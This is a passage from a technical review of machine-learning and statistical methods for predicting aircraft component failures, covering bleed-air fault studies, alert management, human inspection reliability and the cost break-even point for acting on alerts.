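| Lin and colleagues | Bleed air; A320, A321, 777 and 787 | At least 130 confirmed faults | By time within the run-up to each fault | MultiROCKET: 45% precision at 10% recall | Best network: 60% precision at 10% recall |
| Wang and colleagues | Bleed air; A320, A330 and C919 | Number not reported | Not reported | DLinear: found no C919 faults | C919: 95% precision, 91% recall |
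| Zhang and colleagues | Air compressors on several airliners | 18 planned removals | One compressor held out at a time | Boosted trees with a fixed time scale: average error 1,276 hours | Gaussian process (not a network): 412 hours |
| *Data-Driven Predictive Maintenance for Aircraft Components Through Sparse Event Logs* | 80 part numbers; more than 500 aircraft | About 17,800 maintenance events, including work on parts that had not failed | 80% training and 20% test for each part number | None on the original inputs | Random forest on an autoencoder's output beat DeepHit |

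None of the four papers describes a silent trial or a test on later flights by aircraft excluded from training. In the Turkish dataset, 51% of the records are maintenance events, so its precision figures would not apply to a fleet in which almost every part is healthy on a given day.

### Some faults are much easier to predict than others

Pneuma's flights date from December 2021 to June 2026. Lin and colleagues label the last 100 flights before each fault as warning flights. The average precision figures, measured at a threshold that catches a tenth of these flights, conceal large differences between faults:

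| Fault | Precision from guessing | VSFormer (best average) | MultiROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|
| A320 sensing line | 15% | 100% | 91% |
| 777 pressure-regulating and shutoff valve | 13% | 94% | 57% |
| A320 high-pressure valve | 29% | 65% | 31% |
| A321 sensing line | 12% | 56% | 100% |
| A320 pressure-regulating valve | 23% | 36% | 20% |
| 787 cabin air compressor | 25% | 29% | 16% |

The guessing column assumes the test flights have the same mix as the whole dataset. On the 787 compressor, the transformer VSFormer was barely better than guessing, although another transformer, PatchTST, reached 59%. On the A321 sensing line, the simpler MultiROCKET had a perfect score. An airline that chose one model by its average score would have predicted some faults poorly.

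Even a precision of 100% needs careful interpretation here. For the 777 valve, a tenth of the warning flights in the test set is fewer than 20 flights, and they could all come from one of about eight faults. The training data included earlier flights leading up to the same faults, so the test doesn't show whether the model would recognise the next valve to fail. Lin and colleagues also left out flights between 100 and 500 flights before a fault to keep the two groups separate, but the model would have to classify those flights in service.

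Warning flights also make up 19% of Pneuma's test, a far larger share than an airline would see. At that share, 60% precision at 10% recall implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. If a valve failed once in 10,000 flights, only 1% of flights would be among the last 100 before a failure. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would drop to about 6%. Combining predictions from several flights could raise it, but Pneuma does not test that.

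Raising the threshold may not remove the false alarms. In one example, the linear model DLinear gave a high fault probability to a healthy flight with large pressure swings and a low one to a flight before a real fault. With a stricter threshold, it would still raise that false alarm and miss the fault.

Earlier work on bleed air gave modest results. IJzermans's network at KLM scored 62% at ranking flights shortly before a warning above other flights, where guessing would score 50%. *Aircraft Engine Bleed Valve Prognostics Using Multiclass Gated Recurrent Unit* reports 72% on a similar measure for a network that sorted valves from a fleet of Boeing 737s into ranges of remaining life. The two tasks differ too much to compare the scores directly.

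### Estimating how long a compressor will last

The compressor study is unusual because it follows 18 real parts from installation to removal. Zhang and colleagues measured health by surge margin, which is how far a compressor is from a breakdown of its airflow. The margin shrinks as the blades wear, but it changes about as much between climb and descent as it does over thousands of hours of wear. The researchers therefore kept only readings from high-speed operation in climb and cruise, and averaged them over many flights.

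In one experiment, the training data came from two compressors that had lasted about 6,900 and 6,300 flight hours, and the test data came from three others. The last column of the table below adds a simple comparison that is not in the study. It assumes that every compressor lasts 6,600 hours, the average for the two training compressors, so the predicted remaining life is zero after that point.

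| Test compressor | Actual life (hours) | Average error of the Gaussian process (hours) | Average error of the 6,600-hour assumption (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same aircraft, different position | 9,665 | 1,237 | About 2,600 |
| Different aircraft, same position | 6,600 | 128 | Close to 0 |
| Different aircraft and position | 11,300 | 761 | About 3,700 |

The model's error was 128 hours for that compressor, but subtracting the compressor's age from the average life in the training data would have done at least as well, because the compressor happened to last as long as that average. The model was much more useful for the two compressors that lasted longer. It estimated each compressor's total life from the early decline in its surge margin and adjusted the time scale to match.

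The researchers trained the model on 17 compressors and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until each of the 18 had been tested. The average error was 412 hours. The error was below 600 hours for 14 compressors and between 877 and 1,283 hours for the other four. For three of those four, the early surge-margin trend was unusually hard to distinguish from operating noise. The researchers suggest checking for this in the first 20% of observations so that planners would know when not to rely on the estimate.

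Two features of the study limit its use to an airline. All 18 lives ended in planned removals, so the model was trained to predict when people would choose to remove a compressor, and some of the compressors may have had useful life left. The model predicts the fraction of life remaining, which Zhang and colleagues converted into hours by multiplying it by the compressor's actual total life. A planner wouldn't know the total life in advance and would have to use an estimate, which in one case was 21% too high.

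### Do networks beat simpler methods?

The evidence from real fleets is mixed. At KLM, a random forest matched the network. In Pneuma, the best network beat MultiROCKET on average but not on every fault. The Turkish researchers used a network to compress the inputs and a random forest to make the prediction, which together beat DeepHit. But they did not test the random forest on the original inputs, so the experiment cannot show whether the compression helped.

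Networks compare better with the simple rules that many airlines use. *Rare Failure Prediction via Event Matching for Aerospace Applications* (2019) describes fixed-threshold rules as common in aircraft maintenance, although they detect only simple faults and raise many false alarms. *High-Fidelity Fault Detection in Aircraft Bleed Systems* (de Werd, 2025), a master's thesis on wide-body twin-engine aircraft, compares an industry-standard model with a GRU network. Because there were few real failures to train on, de Werd used a second network to generate synthetic ones. The GRU trained with these added failures offered four times the operational savings of the industry-standard model and 50% more than the GRU trained without them, which implies that the GRU alone offered about 2.7 times the standard model's savings. These figures were calculated from the models' predictions, not measured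 at an airline.

Methods other than neural networks can also make useful predictions from fault messages. The Turkish paper cites an earlier study in which a random forest used logs from aircraft central maintenance systems to predict unscheduled replacements. More than 70% of its predictions were correct, and it predicted over half of the replacements that occurred.

Wang and colleagues at Boeing explain why simpler methods work so well. A component's history may cover thousands of flights, each with tens of thousands of time steps, which was too long for the networks available when they wrote in 2023. They therefore summarise each flight first, often with engineers' help. That leaves only a few hundred component histories, few of which end in failure. They warn that deep learning might not work well on so few cases and suggest methods based on decision trees instead. Larger networks can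 now process longer recordings, but this doesn't increase the number of failures available for training.

Published research may not represent current practice. Pavlyuk and Alomar left industry reports out of their review, though they acknowledge that companies often document working systems only in such reports. The models airlines use may therefore be better or worse than those in the journals.

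### Moving a model to another fleet

A new type of aircraft has few recorded failures, so airlines want to reuse what a model has learned from older types. Wang and colleagues had about 500 hours of C919 data. They first trained their network, BasGPT, to fill in hidden stretches of sensor recordings from the A320, A330 and C919, a task that needs no fault labels. They then adjusted less than 0.1% of its weights using labelled examples. The network found 91% of the C919 faults with 95% precision, whereas the same network without that initial training found none.

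This is promising, but it doesn't establish that knowledge of Airbus faults helped on the C919, because the first stage included unlabelled C919 recordings, which may account for much of the improvement. In a separate experiment, the researchers used only Airbus data for that stage and then moved the network to the C919. Its average error in predicting normal readings was 0.061, compared with 0.083 without the Airbus data, but they do not report how many faults it found. In their examples, the network recognises faults already in progress, which may give an airline little or no lead time.

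The advantage was not consistent across aircraft types. On the A330, a competing transformer had a slightly higher F1 score (0.73 against 0.72), a measure that combines precision and recall. The paper's F1 score of 0.95 for the A320 appears to be wrong, because the reported precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.91 give 0.89.

Zhang and colleagues found that even on one aircraft, compressors in different positions start with different surge margins, so the same reading may come from a new compressor in one position and a worn one in another. They corrected for this by comparing each compressor's later readings with its first ones. Other transfer work is at an earlier stage. In *Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Prognostics Using Multimodal Knowledge for RUL Prediction*, Goglio, Zarouchas and Arias Chao plan to adapt models from the Airbus A220 to the A320neo, but they have so far reported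 results only for simulated engines.

### When the aircraft changes

A model can also become less reliable on the fleet it was built for, which engineers call drift. Wang and colleagues at Boeing describe several causes. New control software can change how a healthy part behaves, as can a replacement temperature sensor if the part's controller relies on its readings. Long periods on the ground, such as during the COVID-19 pandemic, can also change a part's behaviour while the aircraft records little data.

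A modified part may fail in a new way, as the redesigned 737 MAX valve did, so that the old warning signs no longer apply. Even if the warning signs stay the same, precision can fall because the part fails less often. Suppose a redesigned valve fails half as often in the earlier example of 90 true alerts and 50 false ones. The model then gives 45 true alerts and still about 50 false ones, so precision falls from 64% to 47%.

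Engineers can watch for drift by tracking the alert rate and the average residual for each software version and part number. A sudden change across all aircraft with new software suggests that the model needs retraining, not that all their valves are failing. These checks can miss a change that affects only failing parts, and engineers will notice it only when parts fail without alerts. After retraining a model or changing its threshold, they need to test it again on flights not used to make the change, preferably with another silent trial.

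### Judging an alert after acting on it

If mechanics replace a valve because of an alert, nobody can observe when it would have failed. The workshop's findings on the removed valve are the best substitute, but they can make a model look worse or better than it is.

Suppose ten valves would have failed during a year and the model gives a timely alert for six of them. Mechanics replace all six, but the workshop finds damage in only four because the other two have intermittent faults. The records show four correct alerts, two false ones and four failures without an alert. Precision calculated from these records is 67% and recall is 50%, but the true figures are 100% and 60%.

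The opposite error occurs when a workshop counts ordinary wear as confirmation of an alert. If it finds worn seals in 80% of the valves removed after an alert, the model seems to have a precision of 80%. But if it finds the same wear in 60% of valves removed for unrelated reasons, many of the valves with alerts may have had plenty of life left. For a fairer check, the workshop would define in advance how much damage counts as an approaching failure, then examine both groups of valves without knowing which had triggered an alert.

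Mechanics may also inspect a part after an alert and leave it in place if they find nothing wrong. If the part soon fails, the alert was right and the inspection missed the damage, but if it lasts for another 2,000 flights, the alert was almost certainly false. Airlines can learn from these cases only if they keep tracking the part after closing the alert.

Historical data cannot show how well this process would work, because no inspections followed the model's alerts at the time. Wang and colleagues at Boeing suggest simulating the inspections, with an assumed probability that mechanics would find the damage. The result depends heavily on that probability. If a model gives timely alerts for 90% of failures but inspections find the damage only half the time, mechanics will prevent 45% of the failures.

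## What do engineers do with an alert, and how does it compare with inspection?

An alert usually goes to the airline's maintenance control centre, which coordinates repairs across the fleet. Boeing's *Airplane Health Management* describes a service that sends alerts and recommended repairs before the aircraft lands, so the airline can have a part and a mechanic ready.

A controller at the airline first decides whether to act on the alert. The controller might check whether the aircraft has related faults, whether mechanics changed the part the night before, and whether the next airport has a spare. The controller then accepts the alert, rejects it or lets it expire. If the job goes ahead, a mechanic tests or replaces the part, and a workshop examines any part the mechanic removes.

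The workshop's findings then need to reach the people who wrote the alert. This is difficult because the airline has the logbook, the supplier often has the dismantled part, and the manufacturer may have written the alert. Boeing describes a case where the exchange worked. A 787 operator searched its flight recordings and found a pattern that identified mechanical wear in a motor-driven compressor. Boeing helped validate the pattern and developed an onboard alert for all users of its service. Boeing does not say how many failures the alert has caught or how many false alarms it has produced.

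### The life of an alert

Boeing's catalogue contains thousands of alerts, and Sindewald and colleagues propose a way to manage them from first request to retirement. They track two rates:

$$\text{alert rate}=\frac{\text{alerts}}{\text{fleet flight cycles}},\qquad \text{utilisation rate}=\frac{\text{alerts acted on}}{\text{fleet flight cycles}}.$$

If a fleet makes 100,000 flights and receives 200 alerts, and airlines act on 120 of them, the alert rate is 2 per 1,000 flights and the utilisation rate is 1.2 per 1,000. If engineers then tighten the threshold, and airlines act on 90 of 100 alerts over the next 100,000 flights, the utilisation rate falls to 0.9 even though the share of alerts that airlines act on rises from 60% to 90%. The two rates therefore need to be read together.

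Before release, engineers set a minimum performance based on cost and try the alert on live data with a few users. Its working life then has four periods:

| Period | What happens | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Burn-in | Airlines get used to the alert and may not act on it yet | Whether it appears more or less often than expected |
| Optimisation | Airlines act on it more often and send feedback | Utilisation, lead time and computing load |
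| Steady state | Utilisation settles | Whether the alert prevents the target failures |
| Stagnation | The alert rate or utilisation drops markedly | Whether to retire the alert |

The length of the burn-in should depend on how often the alert and the failure occur. If a valve fails once in 20,000 flights and the fleet makes 10,000 flights a month, engineers can expect only three failures in six months. After three months, they would be judging the alert on one or two failures. Sindewald and colleagues say that alert performance is often "measured prematurely or not at all". They report no performance figures for their own alerts and leave them to future work.

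An alert should be retired if it never reaches the minimum performance, if a redesign removes the fault, if new onboard software does the job better, or if the system it runs on no longer supports it. Sindewald and colleagues want a review board to decide and to record the reasons, so that a later team does not rebuild the same alert. They warn that keeping obsolete alerts tires operators and makes them distrust the rest.

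### A torn seal on the 737 MAX

One example is Boeing's alert for torn seals in the 737 MAX's fan air modulating valve. Sensors measure the valve's position and the pressure and temperature of the hot engine air, and a controller sends the readings to the aircraft's data system.

The first version ran on the ground, where recordings arrived one to two days late. For an aircraft that makes five flights a day, that delay meant five to ten fewer flights of warning. The later version runs onboard and avoids the delay. Some airlines lack the onboard system it needs, so Boeing is also preparing a version for the older snapshot system.

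The supplier's redesign of the valve made all three versions of the alert obsolete on modified aircraft, so Boeing is switching the alerts off for airlines that report having made the change. So many valves needed modifying that the work has taken many years and is still unfinished. Until it is finished, a controller who receives an alert needs to know which kind of valve the aircraft has. Airlines have also asked for an alert for the modified valve, but Boeing is still waiting for the motor-current readings it expects to need.

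Sindewald and colleagues call the first alert a success without stating how many failures it predicted. A fall in valve-related delays would not prove that the alert succeeded, because the redesign also reduced failures. Boeing says the engineers based the alerts on a physics model, so the case supports early warning from sensor data but not neural networks in particular.

### Why acting on an alert does not prove it right

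Utilisation is easy to measure because the software records what each user did with an alert. Checking whether an alert was correct requires removal records, logbooks and workshop reports. Sindewald and colleagues therefore suggest using utilisation to decide which alerts to examine. They would treat alerts that airlines usually accept and complete as good, and calculate precision and recall only for those that airlines most often reject or ignore.

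This saves work, but it can miss a bad alert that people trust. If airlines replace a valve after every alert and half of those valves are healthy, utilisation looks excellent and nobody checks the precision. An accurate alert can also look bad if it expires because the airline has no spare or another alert has already reported the same fault. It may also be useful to an engineer planning next month's work but not to a controller dispatching tonight's flight. Sindewald and colleagues recommend checking for missing data and parts shortages before blaming the alert.

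Boeing says it also checks whether the alerted condition goes away after the airline acts. That is a better measure, but an alert caused by a brief fluctuation will clear regardless of what the mechanic does. Replacing a healthy valve can also fix a fault in its connector, because the mechanic unplugs and reconnects it during the replacement. A workshop examination of the old valve could show that it was healthy.

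Widespread use of a service is even weaker evidence that its alerts are correct. *Predictive Maintenance Uptake High Despite Privacy, Security Challenges* (Batey, 2026) reports from a conference panel that the overwhelming majority of business-aviation customers use their manufacturer's predictive maintenance. The panelists represented engine, avionics and aircraft manufacturers, which have an interest in presenting their services as popular.

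### False alerts and trust

False alerts take up a controller's time even if no mechanic touches the aircraft. At the 8% precision in the earlier example, a controller would handle about 12 alerts for each correct one. Raising the alert threshold would reduce this workload but could cause more real faults to be missed. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that maintenance companies were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

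False alarms led F-35 maintainers to distrust the fighter's logistics system, ALIS. DOT&E (2024), a report by the Pentagon's operational test office, describes how ALIS processes aircraft data to identify faults and track the remaining life of critical parts. Gizmodo's *AI Has Enshittified America's Advanced Stealth Fighter* quotes the office's finding that efforts to reduce the high false-alarm rate had made little progress. Engineers used software filters to screen out false alarms, but new aircraft software and hardware kept producing new ones before the filters could be updated. Maintainers received work orders that required no repair and developed their own ways around the system.

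Bad data can also keep a serviceable aircraft on the ground. Air Force Times' *Bad data in F-35 logistics system resulting in lost missions* (2019) reports that the military grounded jets that ALIS had wrongly listed as unable to fly missions. Besides raising false alarms, ALIS was slow, hard to use and often short of correct data, which added to the distrust. Neither Gizmodo's article, which calls ALIS an AI system, nor the test office's report describes a neural network. The same distrust could arise with any system that issues too many alerts, whether or not it uses one.

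People can also miss a valid warning, as happened before a Sikorsky S-92 helicopter accident in 2016.

### How reliable are human inspectors?

More than 80% of inspections on large airliners are visual, according to the FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996). Visual inspection also includes listening, feeling, smelling and shaking parts. Engineers describe an inspector's ability by the probability of detection, the chance of finding a crack of a given length. They usually summarize it with $a_{90}$, the length at which this chance reaches 90%. A stricter version, $a_{90/95}$, accounts for the limited number of test cracks. Engineers can be 95% confident that inspectors will find at least 90% of cracks of that length, according to AFGROW, a reference site on crack growth.

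In the FAA study, twelve experienced inspectors from four US airlines each spent two days on a set of tasks at Sandia National Laboratories. Most were on a real Boeing 737, but one used manufactured panels with cracks of known length beside the rivets.

| Task | Defects present | Found by each inspector | False calls by each inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riveted panels | 117 cracks | 22 to 77 | 2 to 40, at 382 sound sites |
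| Brackets in the fuselage roof (11 inspectors) | 24 cracked brackets | 12 to 21 | 1 to 12, on 74 sound brackets |
| Major corrosion | 7 areas | 5 to 7 | Not counted |

On the panels, $a_{90}$ was between 0.16 and 0.36 inches (4 to 9 mm) for eleven inspectors and 0.91 inches (23 mm) for the twelfth. In an earlier experiment on the same type of panel, $a_{90}$ was typically about 0.10 inches (2.5 mm) for inspectors using eddy-current instruments, which induce small electric currents in the metal and detect how a crack disturbs them.

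Videos of the panel task showed that inspectors mostly missed cracks because they never noticed them. They located only 44–69% of the visible signs of cracks, but most inspectors correctly judged the majority of the signs they noticed. An inspector's score on one task was also a poor guide to his score on another. The inspector who did worst on the panels often saw cracks but dismissed them, yet on the aircraft itself he found 12 of the 13 most obvious flaws, one of the best results. The researchers suspected that the cracks in the panels did not look the way he expected.

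Airliners may still have been safe despite the missed cracks. Many of these cracks were shorter than those manufacturers expect inspectors to find when setting inspection intervals, and inspectors may find a growing crack at a later inspection. But repeated inspections help less if a crack is in a place that everyone finds hard to see. The figures come from only twelve people and are 30 years old.

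Tiredness also has some effect on inspectors' accuracy. Flight Safety Foundation (1996) describes two studies of rivet inspection in which misses and false alarms increased during each session of a simulated day shift, and from the first session to the second. In one of the studies, the differences in the rate of mistakes were "relatively small".

### What each method can find

Inspectors and sensors mostly look for different things. One crack in the 737's bulkhead was thought to be 8 to 11 inches long, but fittings hid most of it. The job card described where such cracks usually appear, yet only five of the twelve inspectors reported this one. A model using engine temperatures and valve positions would have done worse, because the crack would have left no clear trace in those readings. Early corrosion under a floor would also leave no clear trace, nor would a wire that is rubbing against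 a bracket but has not yet worn through its insulation.

A visual inspector cannot see a seal starting to tear inside a closed actuator, or notice that a pressure has been slightly high on six of the last seven flights. Sensors that measure the relevant quantity directly can replace some manual checks. Boeing's examples on the 787 include tyre pressure and brake wear.

An alert could help inspectors by showing them where to look. In the FAA study, some inspectors used the job card only to find the boundaries of the area, while others used its details to search the most likely places. The researchers linked the use of job cards to better performance. But a conspicuous fault can draw attention away from others. All twelve inspectors reported a frame that had cracked through, but only three reported another visible crack about five inches above it, and only four reported a crack in the attachment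 meant to hold if the frame failed. Some may have stopped looking because, as one inspector said, they expected mechanics to repair the whole area. Mechanics who replace the part named in an alert could miss nearby damage in the same way.

Relying on the absence of an alert is also risky. Suppose that inspectors find 70% of damaged parts, about the average for the brackets in the FAA study, and that a model gives a timely warning for 60%. If their misses are independent, together they catch 88%. If inspectors become less careful about parts without an alert and find only 40% of the damage there, the total drops to 76%. If the airline stops inspecting those parts, the total drops to 60%, which is worse than the 70% from inspection alone. The model cannot warn of damage that the sensors cannot detect, so if inspectors become any less careful, they will miss more of that damage.

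### Software and inspectors on the same parts

*Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* (2022), from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, gave people and software the same aircraft parts to judge. The people were 50 engine-maintenance workers, 18 of whom were full-time inspectors. They looked for compressor-blade damage in photographs, in borescope images (taken by a camera inserted into an assembled engine) and on real blades they could touch.

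| Test | Number of items | People's accuracy | Technology's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of blades | 118 | 76.2% | 48.8% (conventional image processing) |
| Borescope images | 20 | 63.8% | 47.4% (neural network) |
| Blades in the hand | 26 | 84.0% | 100% (3D scanner) |

The people did better than both kinds of image software but worse than the scanner, though the scanner took about 55 seconds per blade and they took 22. The neural network took only a fortieth of a second per image and raised about half as many false alarms as the people did, but it missed every bent blade. When it processed the same images again, it gave the same results, including the same mistakes, whereas people agreed with their earlier judgements 82.5% of the time.

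The accuracy figures are easy to misread because most of the blades had defects. In the photograph test, the software found 42.2% of the defects and wrongly flagged 27.8% of the good blades. Its overall accuracy was 48.8%, which, combined with those rates, implies that about 78% of the blades had defects. A program that rejected every blade would therefore have been about 78% accurate, slightly more than the people were.

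The borescope comparison may also understate what neural networks can do. The network was a commercial prototype from 2022 or earlier, and a current one would probably do better. The researchers tested it on single images, although it would normally receive video showing each blade from several angles. They also chose many borderline defects.

This study tested whether software can recognise damage that is already visible. No published study appears to have compared inspectors with a model that forecasts failures from sensor readings, using the same aircraft parts. An airline could make the comparison with parts due for removal at a fixed limit. It would record the model's forecast and the inspector's verdict for each part, then have a workshop dismantle every part, including those that neither had flagged.

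### Faults that maintenance introduces

Each time mechanics remove a part, they may damage a connector, fit a seal badly or leave a tool behind. According to FAA and International Air Transport Association figures cited by the Canterbury researchers, incorrect maintenance began the chain of events in one in three accidents and one in four deaths. These figures are second-hand, and because "incorrect maintenance" could include a missed crack as well as a badly fitted part, they don't show how often removing a part creates a new fault.

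The effect of alerts on this risk depends on how many removals they add. Suppose mechanics replace 100 valves a year because of alerts, and 60 of those valves are about to fail while 40 are healthy. The 60 would have needed replacing soon anyway, so the alerts add only 40 removals. If mechanics introduce a fault in one removal out of 200 (an invented rate), the extra removals cause one new fault every five years. That is worth accepting to prevent 60 failures a year if each would have delayed a flight, but it may not be if the failures cause little trouble and a badly fitted valve could leak hot air onto wiring.

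Prediction could also reduce these mistakes. A planned repair in a hangar gives mechanics more time than an urgent one at the gate, and monitoring may remove the need to open some panels for routine checks. Airlines could measure the net effect by comparing faults in the first flights after a part is removed because of an alert with faults after the same part is removed for other reasons.

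## When does acting on predictions cost less than a fixed schedule?

An airline can run a part until it fails, replace it at a fixed age or replace it when an alert arrives. If a failure would endanger the aircraft, the airline cannot run the part to failure, even if that would be cheapest. For other parts, the cheapest policy depends on how the part fails, what each kind of removal costs and how often the alerts are right.

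Suppose a valve lasts 10,000 flight hours on average. A failure in service costs 100,000 dollars ($c_f$), including the delay, a planned replacement costs 30,000 ($c_p$), and a needless removal costs 20,000 ($c_n$). These prices are invented. Running every valve to failure then costs 10 dollars per flight hour.

### Replacement at a fixed age

Now suppose that mechanics replace each valve when it fails or reaches age $T$, whichever comes first. The long-run cost per hour is the expected cost of one valve divided by its expected time in service:

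$$g(T)=\frac{c_p\,R(T)+c_f\,F(T)}{\int_0^T R(t)\,dt}.$$

Here $R(t)$ is the chance that a valve survives to age $t$, and $F(t)=1-R(t)$ is the chance that it fails before then. If the failure rate is a constant $\lambda$, then $R(t)=e^{-\lambda t}$ and the integral equals $F(T)/\lambda$, so

$$g(T)=\lambda c_f+\lambda c_p\,\frac{R(T)}{F(T)}.$$

The first term is the cost of running the valve to failure. The second term is always positive, so any age limit makes the valve more expensive, because the airline pays for planned replacements that don't prevent failures.

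The last column below is for a valve that wears out. It assumes the same average life, but a failure rate that rises with the square of age (a Weibull distribution with shape 3).

| Replacement age (hours) | Constant failure rate (dollars per hour) | Wear-out (dollars per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 14.62 | 7.35 |
| 7,000 | 12.96 | 6.84 |
| 10,000 | 11.75 | 7.70 |
| 20,000 | 10.47 | 9.98 |
| Never | 10.00 | 10.00 |

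If a component wears out with age, replacing it at about 7,000 hours saves almost a third of the cost. But an age limit could help with only 11% of the component types in Nowlan and Heap's study.

### How often an alert has to be right

Suppose that the failure rate is constant and mechanics remove the valve after every alert. Let $r$ be the recall and $p$ the precision. For each failure that would have happened, the airline still pays for a failure with probability $1-r$, pays for a planned replacement with probability $r$, and makes $r(1-p)/p$ needless removals on average. The cost per hour is

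$$g=\lambda\left[(1-r)\,c_f+r\,c_p+r\,\frac{1-p}{p}\,c_n\right].$$

This is lower than $\lambda c_f$, the cost of running to failure, when $p(c_f-c_p)$ is greater than $(1-p)c_n$, which means

$$p>\frac{c_n}{c_n+c_f-c_p}.$$

With the prices above, the break-even precision is 20,000/90,000, or 22%. This threshold does not depend on recall, so a system that misses most failures can still save more than its needless removals cost, although the net saving will be small.

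In the earlier example of 100,000 component-flights, precision was 8% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 64% with a rate of 0.05%. At 8% precision, each removal loses about $13,000 on average. With the 90% recall in that example, maintaining the valve would cost about $24 per flight hour, more than twice as much as running it to failure. At 64% precision, each removal saves about $38,000 on average, and the cost falls to about $4.70 per flight hour.

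However, those precisions are calculated per flight, and mechanics remove a failing valve only once. The 64% came from 90 correct alerts and 50 false ones. If the correct alerts covered the last ten flights of nine failing valves, and the false ones came from 50 different healthy valves, mechanics who acted on each valve's first alert would make nine useful removals and 50 needless ones. Precision per removal would be 15%, and the airline would lose 370,000 dollars. An airline therefore has to compare the break-even figure with precision per removal.

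A cheap test can make it worth acting on alerts that are usually wrong. Suppose a test on the aircraft costs 2,000 dollars, finds half of the failing valves and never flags a healthy one. At 8% precision, each alert then saves an average of 0.08 × 0.5 × 70,000 dollars, or 2,800 dollars, which is 800 dollars more than the test costs.

IJzermans made a similar calculation for KLM's bleed-air valves. He concluded that both his random forest and his neural network could save money if a false prediction cost less than 0.8 times the benefit of a correct one. By the formula above, that limit corresponds to a precision of 0.8/1.8, or 44%. In the invented example, the ratio is 20,000/70,000, or 0.29, so a model with 44% precision would save money. But he based his calculation on past flights, and his models predicted cockpit warnings, not confirmed failures.

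The break-even figure of 22% applies only if the airline would otherwise run the valve to failure. If the valve wears out and the airline already replaces it at 7,000 hours, alerts have to cost less than $6.84 per hour, instead of $10, to save money. A system with 90% recall would then need about 36% precision, and one with 60% recall would need about 54%. Below 45% recall, even perfect precision would not be enough, because the missed failures would cost too much. These figures assume that the airline drops the age limit when it starts using alerts, and that valves that pass their tests go back into service at the same age. Using both the age limit and alerts might cost less than using either alone.

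### Lost life and running costs

A correct alert also wastes some of the valve's life. If mechanics replace a valve $\ell$ hours before it would have failed, every later replacement comes $\ell$ hours sooner, which costs $g\ell$ at the long-run cost per hour. The monitoring system has running costs too. If they come to $k$ per alert, the break-even precision becomes

$$p>\frac{c_n+k}{c_n+c_f-c_p-g\ell}.$$

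If each hour of valve life is worth 10 dollars, acting on an alert 100 hours before the failure wastes 1,000 dollars and barely changes the break-even precision. Acting 2,000 hours early wastes 20,000 dollars and raises the break-even precision from 22% to 29%, excluding running costs.

Running costs can matter far more. If data links, software and analysts for this valve cost 500,000 dollars a year and produce 50 alerts, the running cost per alert, $k$, is 10,000 dollars and the break-even precision is 33%, ignoring the valve's lost service life. A small airline that paid the same amount for five alerts would spend 100,000 dollars on each. A correct alert saves only 70,000 dollars, so the airline would lose money even if every alert were correct. The system could still save money if the airline used it for many kinds of part or shared its cost with other airlines.

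### Simulated fleets with imperfect forecasts

The formulas omit hangar capacity, and the hangar may be full on the day a part needs replacing. De Pater, Reijns and Mitici (2022), in *Alarm-based predictive maintenance scheduling for aircraft engines*, simulated this problem for 20 aircraft with two engines each. The engine data came from C-MAPSS, and a convolutional network estimated each engine's RUL. Each aircraft flew once a day and had a maintenance slot every 10 to 20 days, and the hangar could take one extra engine job a day. A planned job cost 10,000, a failure 50,000 and moving a job 5,000, in unspecified units.

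The software raised an alarm when an engine's estimated remaining useful life fell below 49 flights. It then multiplied the estimate by a safety factor of 0.44, so an engine with an estimated 45 flights left had a target date 20 days away. The researchers chose these settings with a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters the best settings found so far.

Over ten years, the fleet had 13.6 engine failures on average, compared with 0.1 when the software used each engine's true remaining useful life (RUL). The total cost was about 24% higher than with perfect forecasts. De Pater and colleagues examined one ten-year run with 12 failures. The network had overestimated the RUL each time, by between 4 and 24 days, but the safety factor still put every target date before the failure. The work came too late because in six cases the aircraft had no maintenance slot in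 time, and in the other six another engine had taken the slot. More hangar capacity could have prevented these failures without a better network.

That study compared its alarm system only with perfect forecasts, so it doesn't show a saving over a fixed schedule. Running the engines to failure would clearly have cost more than using the alarms, but this is a weak comparison because an airline would not choose to do that with jet engines. The engines lasted 204 flights on average, so 40 of them would have failed about 700 times in ten years, at a cost of about 35 million, compared with about 9 million for the alarm system.

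In *Dynamic predictive maintenance for multiple components using data-driven probabilistic RUL prognostics* (2023), Mitici, de Pater and colleagues used a neural network that estimates a range of possible remaining lives for each engine instead of a single number. The software runs the network 1,000 times per engine, switching off a random half of the units in most layers each time, and treats the spread of answers as a probability distribution. It then looks for the replacement date with the lowest expected cost per flight of engine life.

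In one of their examples, an engine has made 100 flights and has a 14% chance of failing in the next five. A planned replacement costs 10 and a failure costs 50. Waiting five flights has an expected cost of 50 × 0.14 + 10 × 0.86 = 15.6. Over an expected life of 104.7 flights, that is 0.149 per flight. Replacing the engine immediately costs 10 over 100 flights, or 0.100 per flight, so waiting costs more.

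Mitici and colleagues simulated 50 engines for ten years and compared this method with a plan based only on age, using the same prices and hangar limits for both. The age-based plan estimated each engine's chance of failure from the lifetimes of 568 other engines. It led to about 62 failures, compared with 0.003 under the predictive plan. They report that prediction cut costs by 53% and replacements by 32%, and that perfect forecasts would have saved another 14%.

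The 53% and 32% do not fit the paper's other figures. Together they would mean that the age-based plan replaced at most about 550 engines in ten years, or one every 330 flights. But only 43% of the engines used to build that plan lasted as long as 220 flights. The figures fit much better if the age-based plan cost 53% more than the predictive one and used 32% more replacements. In that case, prediction saved about 35% of the cost and 24% of the replacements.

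The very low number of failures also depends on the generous assumption that the planner could buy an extra maintenance slot on any day for 10, the price of a planned replacement. It did so about 30 times in ten years. For one engine, the estimated chance of failing before its next slot rose from 7.7% to 26.5% in ten days. This raised the expected cost of a failure from 3.85 to 13.25, so the planner bought a slot and replaced the engine immediately. In the earlier study by de Pater and colleagues, an extra slot cost 100 times as much as a planned job, and the planner never used one. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 13.6 failures and almost none.

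Updating the estimates frequently also helped. When one engine had 55 flights left, the network's 1,000 estimates ranged from 62 to 123 flights, so the formula's best date fell after the engine would have failed. The estimates improved about 40 flights before the failure would have happened, early enough to correct the date. A fault that developed in ten flights would have left no time for this correction.

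### Later planning methods

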